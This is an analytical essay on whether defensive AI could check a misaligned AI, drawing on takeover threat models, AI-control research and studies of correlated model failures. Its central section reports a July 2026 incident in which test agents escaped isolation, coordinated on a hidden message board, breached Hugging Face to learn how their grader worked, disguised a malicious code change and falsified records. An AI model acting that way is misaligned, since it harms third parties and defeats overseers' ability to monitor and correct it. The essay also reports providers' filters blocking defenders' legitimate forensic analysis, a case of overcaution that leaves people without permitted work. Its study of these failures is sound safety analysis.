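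Suppose that five ideas would obstruct a takeover (all the numbers here are invented). Experts have a 20% chance of thinking of each one, an honest model accidentally overlooks each one 30% of the time, and a sabotaging model always leaves them out. The experts would then catch the sabotaging model omitting at least one idea about 67% of the time, and the honest model about 27% of the time. Someone who initially put the chance of sabotage at 10% should raise it to about 22% after such an omission, which is unlikely to persuade a company to shut down its best product. If experts caught an omission in each of three separate fields, and the results were independent, the estimate should rise to about 64%. The test is therefore much more useful to a company that has planned to repeat it than to one that tries it once in a crisis.

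Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could already list their ten best ideas for governing OpenAI, and that quite plausibly the company would be carrying out none of them. He didn't think complaining would work. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, answered that it depends on who complains. A few non-profits would have little effect, but the American government together with most of civil society would have a lot. He argued that a company's staff have that sort of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo conceded the point ("OK, fair") and said the situation would be different if everybody at OpenBrain wanted the defences and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few suspicious junior employees.

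Davidson still expected the employees to act, out of self-preservation. In his last reply on the point, Kokotajlo said they would have trouble distinguishing an evil AI from one that behaved reasonably but somewhat differently from how they would like. Some would conclude that it was evil, but they couldn't persuade enough of the others. By then neither disputed that people could check the AI's defensive work. They disagreed about whether a company that believed its AI was aligned would bother, and what it would do with ambiguous results. Davidson and Finnveden also argued over whether a misaligned AI might make a deal with humans against the other misaligned AIs.

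Kokotajlo wanted Buterin to set out the alternative as a story, with a page on what people could start building now, a page on where events would depart from AI 2027, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs would then fail to take over by about 2035 even though company and political leaders trusted them. He predicted that whoever wrote it would get stuck on who builds the tools for resisting persuasion. He thought nobody would have the technical ability until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining them, though he hoped he was wrong. The request is fair, but his own story has a similar gap in its account of the rival companies.

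### A balance that people would have to build

If defences take years and the leading AI might undermine them, the important work has to start while people can still trust the AI that does it. The researcher Steven Byrnes posed the general problem in a 2022 post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI means artificial general intelligence). *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) treats the problem largely as a matter of timing.

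Carlsmith uses a simple model from his preceding essay. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. AI that does AI research pushes the frontier forward, and the stronger AI that results pushes it forward faster. Safe AI can also do safety research, which extends the range and lets people safely use stronger AI for more safety research. Carlsmith wants this safety loop to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. When there are several developers, one developer's caution does not guarantee that the others will be cautious.

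The plan relies on what he calls a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve the world's defences but, given the precautions people have taken, can't yet disempower humanity. He isn't sure that this period will exist, or last long if it does. During it, people could use AI to prove that important software is secure, watch for rogue AI activity, detect manipulation, and develop cheap diagnostics and vaccines. A sound proof that a program is secure stays valid when a stronger AI arrives, as long as it covers what the attacker does, whereas a monitoring system that has to outthink its target may stop working.

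Carlsmith's list also includes something very close to the symmetry objection. Ordinary AIs operating and competing throughout the economy would make it harder for a rogue one to gain outsized money and influence. He accepts this, but doubts that it is the most useful place for safety efforts to focus. He puts more weight on using AI for alignment research, because aligned AI is what all the other defences need. (In a later essay in the series, Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that he works at Anthropic and speaks only for himself.)

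His main worries are close to those in the LessWrong discussion. People may be unable to judge the AI's safety work or get its best effort, the AI may sabotage safety work in particular, and an AI good enough to help may already be good enough to go rogue. Time and political will may also run short. Although the sweet spot doesn't remove any of these problems, it gives a reason to test for sabotage early, on weaker models whose work human experts can still judge. Davidson's own example used Agent-1, which is much weaker than the models that take over.

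*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives some support to building defences in advance. In its mathematical model of financial crises, AI that detects and responds to trouble helps with reversible losses, but AI helps with irreversible, system-wide losses only when defenders use it for prevention. The paper concludes that AI favours attackers in those extreme cases, even if it favours defenders in ordinary ones. The model doesn't cover AI takeover, but a takeover would also be irreversible.

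### What each view would expect to see

If integration produces a balance without special effort, as Hanson's picture suggests, failures should mostly stay within one system or company, and customers should replace whatever failed. Ordinary demand should produce defensive products at about the same time as the threats appear. Some weak systems should attack too early and lose. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes such early attempts as plausible, since a system facing shutdown has little to lose.

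Christiano's account and Hanson's predict much the same thing for a long time: AI would be useful, and people would fix the small failures. A record without major failures therefore does little to decide between them. Better evidence for Christiano's view would be monitors that make the same mistakes as the systems they monitor, or unconnected systems that fail in the same crisis. Evidence for Demski's and Kokotajlo's version would be AI that does worse at defensive research than at other research of similar difficulty, and a shrinking number of independent developers.

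If the balance has to be built, the outcome should depend on preparation. Two countries with access to the same AI would fare differently in the same attack if only one had spent years securing its software. Defences would also tend to come late wherever nobody had a reason to pay for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI takeover, gave a possible example in the discussion of Buterin's essay when he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of psychosis that another AI had induced, and why nobody had built it beforehand. Buterin pointed to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone for things like false rumours and dangerous links. The difference may be that many people already knew they wanted protection from scams.

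## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, with AI on both sides

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. OpenAI, Hugging Face and three outside investigators have published accounts, making this the best-documented clash so far between AI attackers and AI defenders.

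### How the attack unfolded

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure its models' full abilities. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, about 22%, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some found a way to exchange messages, and some found a way onto the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material about the test.

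OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part on 21 July, writing that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), also describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) later gave a somewhat different motive. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours, but they believed that the program marking the test would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

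According to the excerpt in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those four and a half days inside the company's systems. Based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July.

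OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had several earlier chances.

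| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
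| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same incident |
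| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In June the on-call staff correctly concluded that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. In July the responders repaired the damage, but their leaders did not realise that the agents had been talking to each other. Better detection would not have helped in either case, because people had received the alerts but misjudged them.

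OpenAI also runs monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work, but it had not applied them to these tests. It now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, since OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. If it is roughly right, though, OpenAI might have prevented the attack with a defence it already had. The 100-unit example does not account for defences left unused.

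AI raised the first alarm at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July credits language models that separate real signals from daily noise in its security data. noze adds, from the later timeline, that several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not prioritize them enough to connect them. The agents got in early on a Saturday. Hugging Face wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week", and it then changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that it lost time over the weekend.

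The attack had already lost much of its force by the time Hugging Face acted. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. The defenders therefore never had to shut out the whole group while it was organised and growing.

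Hugging Face's security team ended the attack by cutting off network access, replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines, without anything like LeCun's specialised machine. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also says that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, rather than its methods, and recommends familiar remedies such as giving each account as little access as possible. This supports Carlsmith's case for preparing defences in advance, because Hugging Face could have limited the damage with ordinary security work before the attack, without using AI.

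### The models that would not help

Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to establish a timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first used leading commercial models running on their developers' servers. It had to send them large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Fortune (2026) later identified them as Anthropic's, and noze lists them as Claude Opus and Fable.

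Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that Hugging Face had also used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but in its own account the company says only that it used the model for the analysis.

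The outside investigators had the same problem a few weeks later. OpenAI had invited them in, but its filters at first got in the way of their analysis, and they described the unfiltered access it then gave them as crucial. So the problem occurred with more than one provider, and it affected invited investigators as well as a victim working in a hurry.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the quickest way to provide them. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but people can accept his practical point without sharing his view of them. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the episode as a reason to stop limiting American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. That conclusion is harder to support, because OpenAI had switched off its own filters for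 the test. Wijk and colleagues did not study the question, but thought those filters would likely have blocked many of the attackers' actions. The defenders were at a disadvantage because filters applied to them and not to the attackers. Loosening filters for everybody would also help human criminals.

Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need one. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. Either arrangement has to be in place before an attack. The 100-unit example allowed for operators who couldn't tell whether their AI was loyal, but here the defenders lost the use of the commercial models because the providers' filters couldn't distinguish honest users from dishonest ones.

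The episode still gives some support to Buterin's view that defenders' AI need not match the strongest AI. OpenAI described the main attacking model as even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model at the time. According to press reports that Forlini cites, GLM-5.2 was about as good as the previous generation of American models, and it was good enough for the investigation. It also came from a different developer, so it was less likely to share whatever flaw had led the OpenAI agents to attack. But GLM-5.2 was analysing an attack that had largely finished, so the case does not show whether a weaker model could have held off a stronger one during the attack.

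### How separate agents became a group

Most of what is publicly known about how the agents worked together comes from a report by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of access to its models and could remove confidential details from their report. They covered events only up to 13 July, so they did not examine the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

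They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a single message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. One agent with a large remaining budget began handing out work to others, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators sampled at random had received tasks that traced back to it. Agents sometimes ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. They also got in each other's way. In one message, an agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work.

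This case counts more against Barnett's doubt that copies of one model would automatically act together than against Ngo's view that opposition makes coordination hard. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and they were doing similar tasks. They also faced little opposition, since most of the people who could have stopped them didn't know what was happening.

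Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Others left after judging the attack unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the task did not cover attacks on outside companies. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on.

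Premise 3 of the symmetry objection, that most other systems stay loyal when one defects, was false among the agents that met on the board. But tens of thousands of agents were running the same test, and most never posted there. Those agents were not necessarily all loyal, because many may not have found the board. OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers. If that holds outside the laboratory, copies of a model doing ordinary work might well stay loyal even when copies in a badly designed test defect.

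### An investigator that had taken part

The three investigators had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

Their report confirms this and treats it as a serious limitation. The analysis agents missed data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

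The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they wrote that their methods were "not robust" to that possibility and that they might not have noticed. Cotra likewise told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small and obvious tests.

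They checked some of the work by hand, tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that sent them and comparing the reconstructed times of 20 actions with exact times supplied by OpenAI. Hugging Face's timeline, built from its own evidence with a different developer's model, puts the height of the attack on the same day. The dates and scale of the attack are therefore better supported than the account of why the agents acted as they did, which depends more on how GPT-5.6 Sol chose and summarised the evidence.

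### An attacker that nobody depended on

The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking money or lasting control. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. An attacker that wanted to cripple Hugging Face could have used the same access to delete or alter data. The modest damage is therefore weak evidence about how well the defence would have contained a hostile system.

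Delangue at first thought that humans had launched the attack. On 20 July he told Forlini that his company had probably caught it before the humans joined in, which had made it easier to beat. In fact no humans had launched it or were going to join in, and the agents had gone as far as their own aims required.

The people involved could also do without the main attacking model. It was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, and every copy ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, and found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Hugging Face had given the agents no work, so it lost nothing it needed when it cut them off. In the argument from integration, the defector already runs things that people can't easily do without, but this attacker ran nothing of that kind.

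GPT-5.6 Sol had a much smaller part in the attack than the other model, and OpenAI kept it on sale. Customers were using it, and the investigators needed it too. The other model, which people could easily spare, did not remain available. This is at most a faint sign that dependence on a model could keep it in service, because OpenAI had good reasons for treating the two differently, including the safeguards on the public version.

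Cotra's view is more alarming than the joint report's. In a personal essay published the same week, she judged that the incident was more than halfway from the test cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, single agents altered a test or read an answer file, while in this one hundreds of agents worked together over several days. She did not predict a takeover within six months, but she expected that by then agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it going. Newer models could then join it and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company and eventually governments handed more of their work to AI.

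This route would be especially bad for the symmetry objection, because it would begin inside a company that builds defenders' AI. Its rivals' models might still be available, as GLM-5.2 was to Hugging Face. The weakest part of Cotra's comparison is that it measures distance along a path whose later stages nobody has seen. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to falsify their own records wanted to fool the program that marked their test, not people. At least one agent did disguise its work from Hugging Face, in the code change with the harmless description. But the agents wrote out their plans, sometimes in capital letters, in records OpenAI could read. Cotra told Axios that relying on stronger test environments alone was a "losing battle", since agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months. By then, such agents might also have learned to keep their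 plans out of the records.

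## Defenders' AI that shares the attacker's weights or flaws

GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, had far less in common with the attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which the outside investigators used. The 100-unit example assumed that 25 of the 70 remaining units shared a weakness with the defectors. The real number could be closer to zero or closer to 70, depending on what the systems share and how often systems that share it fail together.

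### Four things that systems can share

Copies of a model share its weights, so an input that makes one copy misbehave will usually do the same to any other. An attacker that is itself a copy can also show a planned attack to other copies, ask whether they would raise an alarm, and keep changing the plan until they wouldn't. But copies don't always act alike, because behaviour also depends on instructions and circumstances. In July, some copies left the attack while others carried on.

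Two models with different weights can still share a base model, the product of the first and longest stage of training. Developers then train the base model further, for example to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A company might make both a coding assistant and a security monitor from one base model, and a flaw from the first stage could survive in both.

Models from unrelated companies don't share weights, but the companies train on much of the same public internet and copy one another's methods. Abram Demski made this point in the comments on Kokotajlo's post and added that contaminated data has already made one AI act like another.

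Systems can also share the software around the model, such as the programs that give it passwords, tools and updates. Two otherwise unrelated models will both stop working if the same update breaks the computers they run on.

### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose five defending systems each fail to stop a certain kind of attack one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 attacks. Engineers who assess backup equipment, in nuclear plants for instance, often use a simple formula that allows for a common cause. Let p be the failure rate of each system, β the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting all of them at once, and n the number of systems. The chance that all n fail is then about

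βp + ((1 − β)p)<sup>n</sup>

The first term is the chance that the common cause strikes, and the second is the chance that every system fails for a separate reason. With p = 0.1, n = 5 and β = 0.2, the common cause contributes 0.02 and the separate failures only about 0.000003. All five systems fail about once in 50 attacks, which is 2,000 times as often as if their failures were independent.

| Number of defenders | No common cause (β = 0) | β = 0.02 | β = 0.2 |
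|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 38 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 340 | 1 in 49 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 498 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |

When β is 0.2, a third defender helps a little and a tenth adds almost nothing. The only ways to improve much on 1 in 50 are to make each system more reliable or to make the common cause rarer. If β is 1, which is roughly the case for identical copies given the same input, adding defenders doesn't help.

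The formula is crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every system, when a real flaw might disable three out of five. It also treats failures as random, which is reasonable for pumps and valves but not for defences against an intelligent opponent. An attacker that finds an input that disables all five systems will use it every time, so the 1 in 50 figure would matter much less than whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

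### Programs that failed on the same inputs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

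Knight and Leveson asked students to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Nine programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

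Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed at once on two of them. The statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which more than one program failed.

The students had made the same mistakes as people they had never met. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds numbers. More than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake. They found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes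 in the same places.

Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one application, and that N-version programming might still be useful with more versions. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses these critics of misdescribing it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea with language models instead of students. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest-style programming problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from a single model, that share fell below 30%. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming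 language or the instructions. Defenders who use several developers' models should therefore expect some protection, but less than half of what they would calculate by assuming independent failures.

### How alike different developers' models are

Any two good models will agree on most right answers, so their mistakes are a better guide to what they share than their successes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

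Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random choice, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong answers tempting. On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. On the smaller one, the company made a difference of only about 2 points, and each model's accuracy mattered more. Pairs of accurate models agreed on errors most often, even when they came from different companies. So a defender who buys the two best models on the market may get two that are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

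Models with different names and developers can also make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that more accurate models tended to make more similar errors. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance. Harder questions explained little of the increase in similarity. They did not establish the cause, and they had to rely on multiple-choice tests.

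In the same study, nine models graded other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor with this bias would tend to approve the work of an attacker that makes similar mistakes, even if the monitor had no loyalty to the attacker.

Most of these models are old by now. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models (703 pairs), including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They corrected for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models chose each one. On their scale, 0 means no more shared error than chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured how similar two models were by compressing samples of their writing together, since texts with common patterns take up less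 space that way than when compressed separately. The average shared error was 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When they compared the meaning of the answers instead, shared error barely differed between the two ends, at 0.141 and 0.139.

This is encouraging for defenders, who could use such a method to choose dissimilar models without seeing their weights. But the relationship is modest, and even the least similar models shared more errors than expected by chance.

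*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more striking figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These are weaker evidence than they look, because when something happens that nearly everyone thought unlikely, even independent forecasters will all be far off in the same direction.

*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied a task closer to what defenders' AI would have to do, in which groups of AI agents wrote code and reviewed it over several rounds. Security flaws fell by up to half overall, but some types became more common from round to round, partly because the reviewing agents grew overconfident. Many of these types were the same across different models. One was a flaw that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors elsewhere. An attacker with the same blind spot might also overlook these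 flaws, so they would not always help it. They would help it more if it had learned to search for them and the defenders' reviewers had not.

### Wrong answers and wrong goals

All these studies measure unintentional mistakes. They support the worry that several monitors would miss the same attack, but they provide much less evidence about whether several systems would have bad goals at the same time.

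Correlated errors on test questions could overstate the chance that models from unrelated developers would defect together. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often pick the same one, but there are far more ways to have a wrong goal. Companies also share much of the data from which models learn facts, while a model's aims may depend more on the later stages of training, which each company does privately.

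Defenders' AI can also fail without sharing the attacker's goal. The pressure to seem trustworthy that Paul Christiano described exists at every company that trains models by scoring their outputs, so two models with quite different goals could both be useless in a crisis. No one has a test for this problem that is as easy to use as a leaderboard.

The case for shared goals is stronger within a single model family. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue number sequences. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how the student sometimes picked up the obsession anyway, answering a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed on when teacher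 and student had the same or closely matched base models, but generally not when their base models differed.

If that holds for more dangerous traits, a company that trains its security monitor on text written by its main model could pass on a flaw that nobody reading the text would see. A monitor with a different base model would be much safer. The 2026 paper disputes the explanation, though, and attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of adjusting a model by training a small set of added numbers, so the risk may depend on how the company trains. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI, whose models showed the effect reliably, does not publish the details of its service for adjusting models. Results about a love of cats also may not extend to a plan to defect.

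### A faulty update on 8.5 million machines

A flaw in shared software has already disabled a widely used defence. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small update meant to help Falcon recognise new attack techniques, and Windows computers running the program began to crash. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption still spread widely because so many important organisations used Falcon.

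According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made Falcon check 21 pieces of information when its code supplied only 20, so it read past the end of the list. Falcon works deep inside Windows and starts early as a computer boots, so the error crashed the whole machine. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

CrowdStrike had several seemingly separate checks, but none of them made Falcon compare the 21st item with a specific value, as the new update did. The tests allowed that item to match anything, so Falcon never had to read it. Earlier updates had worked because they didn't use it either. The check on the update itself relied on Falcon supplying all 21 items. CrowdStrike also didn't release the update in stages, which would have limited the damage to the first group of customers.

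The fault was in a set of matching rules, which CrowdStrike distinguishes from Falcon's AI models. Any other defensive AI on those machines would have gone down too, however different its weights. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they don't use that file. An organisation with a mixture of operating systems therefore kept some of its machines running.

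CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. But these updates are meant to respond quickly to new attacks, and a customer who waits for others to try one is unprotected against those attacks in the meantime. Fast AI attackers would make waiting more dangerous. The 19 July failure was an accident, and an attacker that could cause such a failure on purpose could also choose what to do while the machines were down.

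### Making defenders different on purpose

Knight and Leveson let their programmers work as they liked, and the programmers made similar mistakes. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied the effect of requiring different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their mathematical model as a generalisation of an earlier one, in which teams worked separately and diversity arose only by chance.

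Suppose half of all attacks are hacking and half are persuasion, and systems built by one method miss 18% of hacking attacks and 2% of persuasion attacks, or 10% overall. Two such systems, even if built separately, will both miss the same attack 1.64% of the time, compared with 1% if their misses were independent, because both are weak against hacking. Now pair one of them with a system built by another method that misses 2% of hacking attacks and 18% of persuasion attacks. It also misses 10% overall, but the two miss the same attack only 0.36% of the time (18% of 2%). Their misses are negatively correlated, so the pair does better than independent systems would.

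An attacker who knew all this would always hack when facing the matching pair, and would get past it 3.24% of the time. It would get past the mixed pair only 0.36% of the time, whichever attack it chose. Deliberate diversity therefore also reduces the attacker's advantage from choosing its method, an advantage that the common-cause formula left out.

Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gets the same result for hardware and says it is theoretically possible to do better than independence, but hard to know that one has. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate different methods for certain systems that need only one working version. For systems that need two working versions out of three, every simple rule seemed to depend on conditions nobody could check in practice. Detecting a defector resembles the first case because one honest alarm may be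 enough, while fighting one resembles the second because it takes many units working at the same time.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot show that systems fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. To be 95% confident that five defenders fail together in fewer than one in 100,000 attacks, testers would have to run about 300,000 realistic attacks without one getting past all five. Defenders who deliberately build different systems will therefore have to rely mostly on arguments about why those systems should differ.

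Diversity also costs money. Building N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as building one, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Extra leading AI models are still expensive because each needs its own enormous training run. A developer who wanted a really different model might also have to avoid the best-known data and methods, which would probably make the model weaker.

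A weaker model can still be worth having if it fails in different ways from the others. If each of five systems failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, but only 2% of those failures had a common cause, all five would fail together about once in 233 attacks, compared with once in 50 for the better but more similar systems. In this example, a government should prefer the weaker set, although a customer buying a single system would prefer one of the stronger ones. Rulers accepted a similar trade-off when they recruited rival forces from different regions or ethnic groups to make them less likely to plot together. Ordinary demand is unlikely to produce this variety, which supports the view that people would have to build the balance deliberately.

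### One company's model against its own copies

The worst case for diversity is that only one developer has a model strong enough to defend against its own. Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that if AI research speeds up enough, the few months that now separate the leading companies could leave every other defence inadequate, and people would have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

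Shared weights push β towards 1 in the common-cause formula. A country could run a million copies as police, auditors and network guards and be little safer against a flaw in the weights than if it ran one. Giving the copies different instructions might help against failures that depend on circumstances, such as the ones OpenAI saw in its hacking test, but it would not help much against an aim that stays the same whatever the instructions.

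Cotra worries as much about the company's leaders as about the model, because they could train it to be loyal to them while the police and armed forces depended on it. She considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each less time to make its models safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders verifying both.

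These measures would make it harder for a company to seize power, but they do less to protect against a defect in the model itself. Selling the leading model to everyone gives defenders more capability, but it also means that attackers and defenders use the same weights. Training the model to obey the law helps only if the training works.

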